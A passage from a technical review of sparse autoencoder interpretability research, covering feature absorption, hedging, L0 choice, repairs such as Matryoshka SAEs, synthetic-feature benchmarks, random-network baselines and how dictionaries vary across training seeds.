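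Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Absorption also appeared in SAEs they trained on two other small models, with both L1 and TopK. Their measure probably undercounts it, since it ignores words that several latents absorb together and cases where the main latent fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to a later token. It is less clear how well first letters represent other concepts, which are rarely so easy to label.

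### When the dictionary is too small

A dictionary may have room for only one of two related features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied an SAE with a single latent, on data where feature p occurs alone on 30 percent of tokens and together with feature c on 10 percent. If the latent points along p, the reconstruction misses c, and the average squared error is 0.10. If the latent tilts about 17 degrees toward c, the error falls to 0.07, because the tilt reduces the error on tokens with both features by more than it increases the error on tokens with p alone.

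This mixing is called feature hedging. The reconstruction term of the loss causes it, and a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent it here because the tilted latent fires on the same tokens as the correct one. Hedging can also occur when the features do not form a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent picks up some of the missing one, though a strong enough L1 penalty can stop this. If they tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature, and the penalty does not prevent this.

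Adding latents removes hedging in these examples when the features are only correlated. But when one feature is the parent of the other, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new latents learn. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which learned to respond to web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that changed most along its direction responded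 to "rel", an attribute used in that code.

### When L0 is wrong

Even a dictionary with enough latents can mix features if too few of them are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18 on artificial data built from 50 correlated features, 11 of them active on average. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At 18 many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features.

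With L0 limited to 5, the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained, incorrect one had an error of 2.73. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at each L0, and by that measure they would reject a perfect dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. In a smaller example, they started training from the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and the latents moved away from that solution.

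Setting L0 too low is a more serious mistake than setting it too high. The SAE still learned the features when training began with L0 too high and lowered it to the correct value, but many latents stayed wrong when training began with L0 too low and raised it.

In the artificial data, decoder directions overlapped least on average at the true L0, so the researchers used this overlap to look for the right L0 in real models. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also detected labeled concepts best when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, which suggests they are too sparse.

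However, the overlap curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, so overlap is better for ruling out bad L0 values than for finding the best one. The first-letter experiments also point to a different range, with single-letter latents cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones. A real dictionary may have no single correct L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

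### Splitting and combining as dictionaries grow

The parent-and-child arithmetic also explains some feature splitting. If the children cover every case of the parent, as commas, periods and the other marks cover punctuation, the parent latent never has to fire. The parent's direction then appears only as a component of the narrower latents.

Unrelated features can merge for the same reason. Representing three colors and three shapes separately takes six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. This merging is called feature composition, and it becomes more likely as the dictionary grows because representing combinations takes more latents.

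In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

Their first method, stitching, inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent is novel, meaning it adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the latent has to replace its counterpart. The researchers could not test every combination, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary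 had a similarity below 0.7 mostly reduced the error.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". The researchers went from 768 latents to 12,288 step by step, adding novel latents and then swapping the others, and the error fell on average in both kinds of step. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, not just coarser versions of larger ones. Some of the larger dictionary's latents also resembled several small-dictionary latents at once, which is a sign of composition.

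Leask and colleagues' second method, the meta-SAE, takes the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE as its data and rebuilds each one from a few meta-latents. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary, using about four meta-latents per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time.

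The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variation in the directions, which is good evidence that many latents share components, as absorption and composition predict. But the other 45 percent could include something specific to Einstein, and a meta-SAE is itself a sparse dictionary with the same biases. Leask and colleagues remained unsure whether canonical units exist and recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

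### Changing the objective

Researchers often compare fixes on SAEBench, a public suite of tests that Karvonen and colleagues released in December 2024. It includes the first-letter measures of absorption and splitting, along with a replacement test. Other tests check whether single latents identify labeled concepts, and whether changing a few latents can change one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing its language.

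The best-known repair is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used five nested dictionaries, the smallest with the first 2,048 latents and the largest with all 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

```
loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²     (x̂_m uses only the first m latents)
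```

If a small inner dictionary has a latent for p but none for c, that latent must also fire on p + c, because the inner dictionary has to reconstruct the input without the larger dictionaries' additional latents. A general latent therefore can't stay off when a specific one fires.

On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE, and needed one latent per letter instead of about three. It explained 70 percent of the variation in activations, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 percent longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these failures are artifacts of the training objective. However, a meta-SAE still explained 42 percent of the variation in the Matryoshka SAE's directions, compared with 55 percent for BatchTopK. On models that play chess and Othello, where the board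 supplies known features, the Matryoshka design had no clear advantage.

The repair also causes hedging. In the small example, an inner dictionary with one latent for p is the same one-latent dictionary that hedges, so its latent tilts toward c. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss to make the two errors roughly cancel. In a toy example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by 0.75 at each smaller level improved several SAEBench scores over both the standard and Matryoshka designs. But a single weight cannot always balance the errors for every feature.

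Orthogonality penalties act on the decoder directions instead. In the small example, the absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with p, while the correct child has 0, so penalizing similar directions discourages absorption. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalizes close pairs, while *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared overlaps of all pairs. But a network may use overlapping directions for related concepts, in which case the penalty pushes the dictionary away from them.

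*C²R* combines this idea with a comparison across tokens. For each latent and its nearest neighbor in direction, it sums the squares of each latent's strengths over a batch, takes the square root of each sum and penalizes the total of the two roots. Suppose 25 tokens have the parent and 5 of them also have the child. The penalty is √25 + √5, or 7.24, for the correct pair and √20 + √10, or 7.63, for the absorbing pair, so it favors the correct pair, reversing the earlier preference. The method also multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine similarity, so it does not penalize latents at right angles. The reversal depends on the parent often occurring without the child, which was true of 88 percent of the absorption pairs that the researchers checked in a trained dictionary.

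They compared four designs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and five training runs each:

| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Overlap with nearest latent | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

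The prediction score is 1 if the model's predictions stay the same after the replacement and 0 if they are as bad as when the activation is set to zero. Small differences in the score matter because this baseline is lenient. The Matryoshka SAE damages predictions about 6 percent more than BatchTopK does, but it has the lowest absorption rate. C²R has the least overlap between latents and no loss in prediction, but its absorption rate is too close to OrtSAE's, given the variation between runs, to show a clear advantage. Dropping C²R's restriction to similar latents reduced absorption further but made reconstruction much worse.

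A hierarchy can also be part of the architecture. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trains top-level and lower-level latents together. It also penalizes overlap between one top-level latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, which discourages duplicates such as several latents for "dog". This penalty would not discourage absorption in the small example. The absorbing pair has encoder directions p − c and √2c and decoder directions p and (p + c)/√2. Each encoder direction is orthogonal to the other latent's decoder direction, so any protection against absorption would have to come from the hierarchy.

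Most of these repairs use only the activations. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also use the network's later computation. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they estimate how much each latent in the smallest reconstruction affects the model's next-token loss. The estimate is the latent's strength multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to its direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 percent of the total estimated effect, freeze those latents' encoder directions and retrain everything else.

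After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. New SAEs built around them matched or improved on the Matryoshka SAE on several SAEBench measures, including absorption. As a control, the researchers froze random directions instead, and training drove those latents' activity toward zero. The method needs several full training runs, and automatic descriptions of the latents became much less accurate at the lowest L0. Freezing the directions still lets a latent's threshold and decoder direction change, so the same latent can behave differently after retraining.

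### Which errors come from the objective

The evidence that the sparsity objective causes errors is strongest for absorption and for mixing at a low L0. In both cases, the correct dictionary has a higher loss than one with the error, even on artificial data that are sparse and linear, as the method assumes. The same errors in a language model are therefore not evidence that the model lacks sparse linear features. Hedging also comes from the loss, but only when the dictionary has too few latents. A larger dictionary should reduce hedging but increase absorption where features form hierarchies.

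It is less clear whether splitting reflects the model or the method. Sparsity explains why a general latent disappears, and the first-letter experiments show that a network can still use the general direction. But separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l" are both accurate, and nobody has shown that one level of detail is correct for every concept.

No repair has fully removed these errors from a language model. The lowest absorption rate in the five-run comparison is 3.6 percent, hedging remained at every dictionary size that *Feature Hedging* tested, and the directions of Matryoshka latents still overlap considerably. Imperfect objectives could explain all of this, but so could the network, if it stores Einstein partly along the directions it uses for scientists and for German. Reconstruction scores cannot distinguish these explanations, because a wrong dictionary can score better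 than the correct one.

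## Tests with known features and tests on random networks

The examples of absorption and hedging involve only a few features, but researchers have also built artificial data with hundreds or thousands. They choose the feature directions and how often each feature occurs, then train an SAE on sums of the active features. These data have exactly the structure an SAE assumes, so a failure on them comes from the method, though language models could still lack a sparse linear basis.

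Other tests use real activations but make either the dictionary or the network random. If this hardly changes a score, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found features the network learned.

### Planted features with equal and unequal frequencies

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built test data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature had a 0.625 percent chance of being active, so about 20 were active per sample, with strengths around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. The features were independent, which rules out absorption.

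BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, so the data contained enough information to determine their directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that because TopK uses a fixed number of latents per sample, there are fewer ways to rebuild the data from wrong directions during training.

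They then made the feature frequencies unequal, as in real text. The most common features occurred about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, in line with a theory that dictionaries learn frequent features first. A rare feature adds little to the average error, so an SAE reduces its loss only slightly by representing it.

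### Good reconstruction with dense codes

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* follows a published plan for testing when SAEs recover features and when they merge them. The plan covers 165 combinations of penalty strength, dictionary size and the share of features that come in parent-and-child pairs. The data contain 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active on average. An SAE counts as successful only if every feature has its own latent whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.95.

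The experiment covered ten of the combinations, with 20 random starting points each. None of the 200 fits recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a latent that met the criterion for merging two features. The median similarity between a feature and its best-matching latent was typically 0.5 to 0.7. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the SAEs activated 12 to 28 times as many latents as there were active features.

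These results suggest that training does not reach the best solution to the sparse objective. In theory, the best solution for one parent and one child includes the merged latent seen in absorption, so such latents should have been common when every feature belonged to a pair, but there were none. Doubling the number of training updates also made little difference, raising the median similarity from 0.727 to 0.729 for the combination with the best alignment.

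The theory, however, assumes the best sparse code for each sample, which an SAE's one-step encoder may not find. The best dictionary for such an encoder could be different, so the SAEs may have reached a minimum that the theory does not describe. In a rough calculation with eight features active in 64 dimensions, interference gives an absent feature a typical reading of about 0.5 in either direction, while the true strengths range from 1 to 2. About eight of the 248 absent features would have a reading above 1, as many as are present, so no threshold would separate the two groups cleanly even if the encoder had the true directions.

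The ten combinations cover only 6 percent of the 165 planned, and nine of them used the same dictionary size. A version that needed less compute used the small-batch training common in practice and covered all 165 combinations with 3,300 fits. It again found no recovery or merging, but a third of those fits had 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features. Both experiments used a single random set of feature directions and the original L1 design, so they provide little evidence about TopK or other later designs.

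### Better encoders and larger benchmarks

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why earlier tests disagreed. Its 16 artificial data sets each contain 3,072 to 12,288 planted features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at once. Feature frequencies range from equal in some data sets to very unequal in others. SAEs did well with few features of similar frequency and badly with many features of unequal frequency. Even at equal frequencies, the average similarity between TopK latents and their matching features fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288.

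Choi and colleagues then kept the trained dictionaries but replaced each encoder's output with a code optimized separately for each sample. For TopK with 3,072 features, the correlation between the latents and the true feature strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 features it stayed at 0.02, because the dictionary itself was wrong.

They therefore used per-sample optimization throughout training and added a penalty on similar latents that are active together. This method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which is good evidence that immature methods explain the failures on this kind of data. But the features occurred independently, so the tests don't show whether the method would also avoid absorption.

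More elaborate encoders can also make recovery worse. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested matching pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly choose the latent that best fits what remains unexplained. These SAEs had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. Increasing the overlap between features improved reconstruction further but made the match worse.

SynthSAEBench is a larger and more complex test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. Two thirds of the features form trees in which a child can occur only with its parent, and siblings never occur together. The features also have weaker correlations and occur at unequal frequencies. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features.

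The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when features were active. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. The probes' task was easier, though, because an SAE is trained to find the features without labels.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their data fits the hypothesis by construction, so the conclusion holds for that data, but it does not show whether language models also fit the hypothesis.

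The ranking of designs also depends on how researchers run the benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues ran it with their own training settings and a different measure of recovery, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. A single benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another.

### How realistic the artificial data are

The data sets differ considerably in how crowded their features are. The table gives the typical similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor, calculated for random directions.

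| Data | Dimensions | Features | Active per 100 dimensions | Similarity to nearest feature | Dependence between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.37 | None |
| *A Dominant Diffuse Phase* | 64 | 256 | 6 to 13 | 0.37 | Parent-and-child pairs |
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072 to 12,288 | 8 | 0.13 to 0.15 | None |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 4 | 0.15 | Trees and weak correlations |

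The features in the first two data sets probably overlap more than those in a language model do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much as the features in their data, and that ten trillion features in a model with 6,000 dimensions would overlap less. The number of features active at once also matters. If an L0 near 200 is right for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the model has about 9 active features per 100 dimensions. That is less than half the figure for the data of Korznikov and colleagues and twice the figure for SynthSAEBench.

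In other ways, the artificial data may be too easy. Its feature directions are random, whereas a real network may give related concepts similar directions, and none of the data sets contains curved concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they depend on one another, so researchers have to guess these settings.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

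On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions. The second could adjust its decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had an encoder fixed at random directions, but could learn its decoder and thresholds.

They trained the SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. They measured reconstruction and ran two of the SAEBench tests. Sparse probing tests how well labeled concepts can be identified, here from the best one or five latents. Causal editing tests whether one attribute of a subject can be changed while leaving others alone. The table shows BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs.

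| Dictionary | Variation explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe latents and then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. The model's accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initialization.

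No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match them. The decoder kept near its random start matches the trained one in editing but does much worse in five-latent probing, scoring 0.72 against 0.85. Guessing scores 0.5, so this decoder loses more than a third of the trained decoder's improvement over chance. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in every reconstruction comparison and in about two thirds of the comparisons for one-latent probing and editing.

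The baselines are also only partly random. A decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in this space usually have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.3, yet editing still scored 0.68 and one-latent probing 0.64. Even when the decoder is completely fixed, the encoder learns which inputs activate each latent. The descriptions and probing scores depend on those activations, so they can be good even if the decoder directions are meaningless.

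The comparison therefore shows that these scores are poor evidence for correct decoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the evaluations, and it does not show that SAEs learn nothing.

### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the network random instead of the dictionary. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on the following versions:

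- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token;
- a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then judged whether marked words in a text fitted the descriptions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models. Bricken and colleagues also found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

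The scoring may be too weak. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Latents from the random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". These latents are easy to describe, so they score well, and the average score hides the difference. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga also takes the result mainly as evidence that automated interpretation is still poor.

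The other reading is that random networks inherit sparse structure from text. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse strengths z but new directions. Even in a network with random weights, a word has the same starting vector each time it appears, and this consistency can survive through the layers. The control removes this consistency, which explains why its latents were so hard to describe. Random networks may also create some apparent sparsity themselves. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they passed data without sparse structure through a small random MLP.

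Both readings can be right. Inherited structure explains why random networks have describable latents, and weak scoring explains why the average score does not distinguish these networks from trained ones. A word detector accurately describes a random network, so the SAE has not failed there. But a similar latent in a trained model may reflect only the text, so finding it is not evidence that the SAE has captured something the model learned.

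### What a fair test would need

A score should at least rank a perfect dictionary first. Chanin (2026) checked this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by comparing 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench with an SAE built from the true directions and activations. One SAEBench test measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, such as one that has learned to associate doctors with men. At the test's standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one.

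Sparse probing did better but could not separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. With 16 latents per concept, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

A test on real activations would need both kinds of random baseline, several training runs and a separate comparison for each score. Researchers using artificial data would need to vary crowding, frequency and hierarchy separately. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase*, for instance, making a feature a child also made it rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of hierarchy and frequency. Researchers would also need to check that the true dictionary is the best solution to the training objective.

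Artificial data could also help answer the question about real networks if some of it violated the linear hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs on data built under several hypotheses and comparing how training proceeds with what happens on language models. If SAEs behaved on language models as they do on curved data, and not as they do on sparse linear data, that would be evidence about the network as well as the method.

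## How much dictionaries change with random seed, training data and size

Researchers can also test a dictionary without knowing the true features by training it twice and checking whether the two runs agree. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90, across SAE designs and settings, with how well the dictionaries matched the planted directions. Those data had a single correct dictionary by construction, but a language model may not have one.

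### Comparing two dictionaries

Latents come in no fixed order, so researchers have to pair them up before comparing two dictionaries. They compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. A simpler method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a partner, and usually gives nearly the same result.

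The method for turning the similarities into a score matters more. Suppose five pairs have similarities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.16. The dictionaries share 80 percent of their latents at a threshold of 0.5, 60 percent at 0.7 and 40 percent at 0.9. The average similarity, which needs no threshold, is 0.70.

Most studies use a threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close, but the threshold is loose enough to hide real differences. In the absorption example, the correct dictionary has the directions p and c, and the absorbing one has p and (p + c)/√2. The two child latents have a similarity of 0.71, so they count as a match even though one of them is wrong.

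Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They pair latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7. This rule would still count both latents in the absorption example as shared, because the parent latents' encoder directions, p and p − c, also have a similarity of 0.71. It would count neither at a threshold of 0.75.

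Two latents with similar directions may still fire on different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore calls an SAE identifiable only if separate runs give nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent strengths. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared the strengths of latents that matched in direction. Over the same tokens, the median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. In that case, at least, latents that matched in direction also behaved alike.

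### Runs that differ only in their random start

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents by the strict rule. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent.

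Across nine Pythia runs, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these latents had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to characters inside longer words. Agreement between runs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or a higher k. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

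With more runs, researchers can estimate how often each latent reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in nearly every run and 10 percent in almost none. Stability in this experiment could therefore be reported as 52, 75 or 90 percent, depending on the measure.

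The unstable latents matter less to the network than one would expect from their number. They fired less often than the stable ones, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

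Unstable latents also tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every run, although the individual directions differed. In an artificial example of how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness theorems guarantee little there. Curved concepts could cause similar ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable latent in GPT-2.

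Agreement between dictionaries distinguishes trained models from random ones better than automated descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds, but many descriptions still scored well. If random networks simply passed on the sparse structure of text, their dictionaries should agree too. This is therefore some evidence against that explanation, unless random weights also make the directions harder to recover.

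The number of active latents, k, has a large effect on how stable a dictionary is across seeds. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the residual stream of Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each k. After 1 billion tokens, 64 percent of latents had a match in both other runs at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128, and only 3.4 percent at k = 256. The activations have 512 dimensions, so the older uniqueness theorems can hold for at most 256 active latents. Most latents at k = 256 rarely or never fired, but even among those in regular use, only about 16 percent were stable.

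Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbors were more likely to reappear in other runs, although they had expected isolated directions to be the most stable. Crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run has to represent. Crowding and five other statistics from a single run together ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87 percent of the time. Researchers could therefore estimate, without retraining, which latents will recur.

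### How much data a dictionary needs

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well long before its latents stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was generally very close to the reference by 25 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, however, 2 percent of latents met a strict rule for matching the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did at 50 million. Two runs on the full data would probably not match completely either, so 100 percent is not the right benchmark for the 29 percent.

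Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as both amounts grow, provided that the objective has only one best dictionary and training finds it. If dictionaries still disagree with ample data, at least one of these conditions probably fails. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share stopped falling at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens, so more data alone is unlikely to remove it.

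### What methods give up for stability

The simplest way to get more agreement between runs is to use the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. Its latents were far more stable in the GPT-2 experiments, with 81 percent recurring in nearly every run and 0.3 percent in almost none. But it explained less of the variation in activations, 83 percent compared with 89 percent for TopK at a similar L0.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency as a goal and report it routinely. They measure it as the average similarity of paired latents, with no threshold. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached 0.80. The researchers chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so this is closer to a best case than a typical result. Tuning for agreement can also worsen reconstruction, because agreement is best at an intermediate k while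 reconstruction keeps improving as k grows.

Rare features were still a problem, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. But low agreement does not always mean the dictionaries are wrong. In an artificial test with 80 features and 160 latents, the SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature.

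Song and colleagues ranked TopK above ReLU for consistency, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from averaging consistency over all latents, which gives rarely active latents the same weight as common ones. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionary had many rarely active latents, which had little similarity between runs.

Archetypal SAEs restrict where directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, grouped the activations of vision models into 32,000 clusters and required each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centers. A relaxed version adds a small correction:

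```
D = W C + Λ
```

The rows of C are the cluster centers. The weights in W are never negative and sum to 1 for each latent, and Λ is the correction, which has a fixed size limit. On the vision model DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained 89.3 percent of the variation, compared with 89.5 percent for TopK.

However, a single dimension accounted for about 17 percent of the total squared length of the dictionary's directions, compared with less than 1 percent for TopK, and some directions nearly duplicated one another. Fel and colleagues see the concentration as useful structure, but near-duplicates are a drawback in a method meant to separate concepts.

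Part of the stability may also come from runs starting with the same dictionary. In the published pseudocode, each latent starts at one of the cluster centers, so runs that use the same centers start with the same latents. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about Gemma Scope, in which Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE. But archetypal SAEs also did better than TopK SAEs on a test with known answers. On images that combined four objects, single latents identified the objects with about 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 82 percent for TopK.

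The method of Choi and colleagues, which optimizes the latents separately for each input, worked on real models as well as artificial data. On two vision and two language models, its directions were 17.6 percent more consistent than the average of six SAE designs, and its latent strengths were 35.9 percent more consistent. However, it lacks the fast encoder of an SAE and has to solve an optimization problem for every activation.

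Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off by building a new dictionary from latents that recur across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. The method requires training several SAEs first.

### A theory of atomic features

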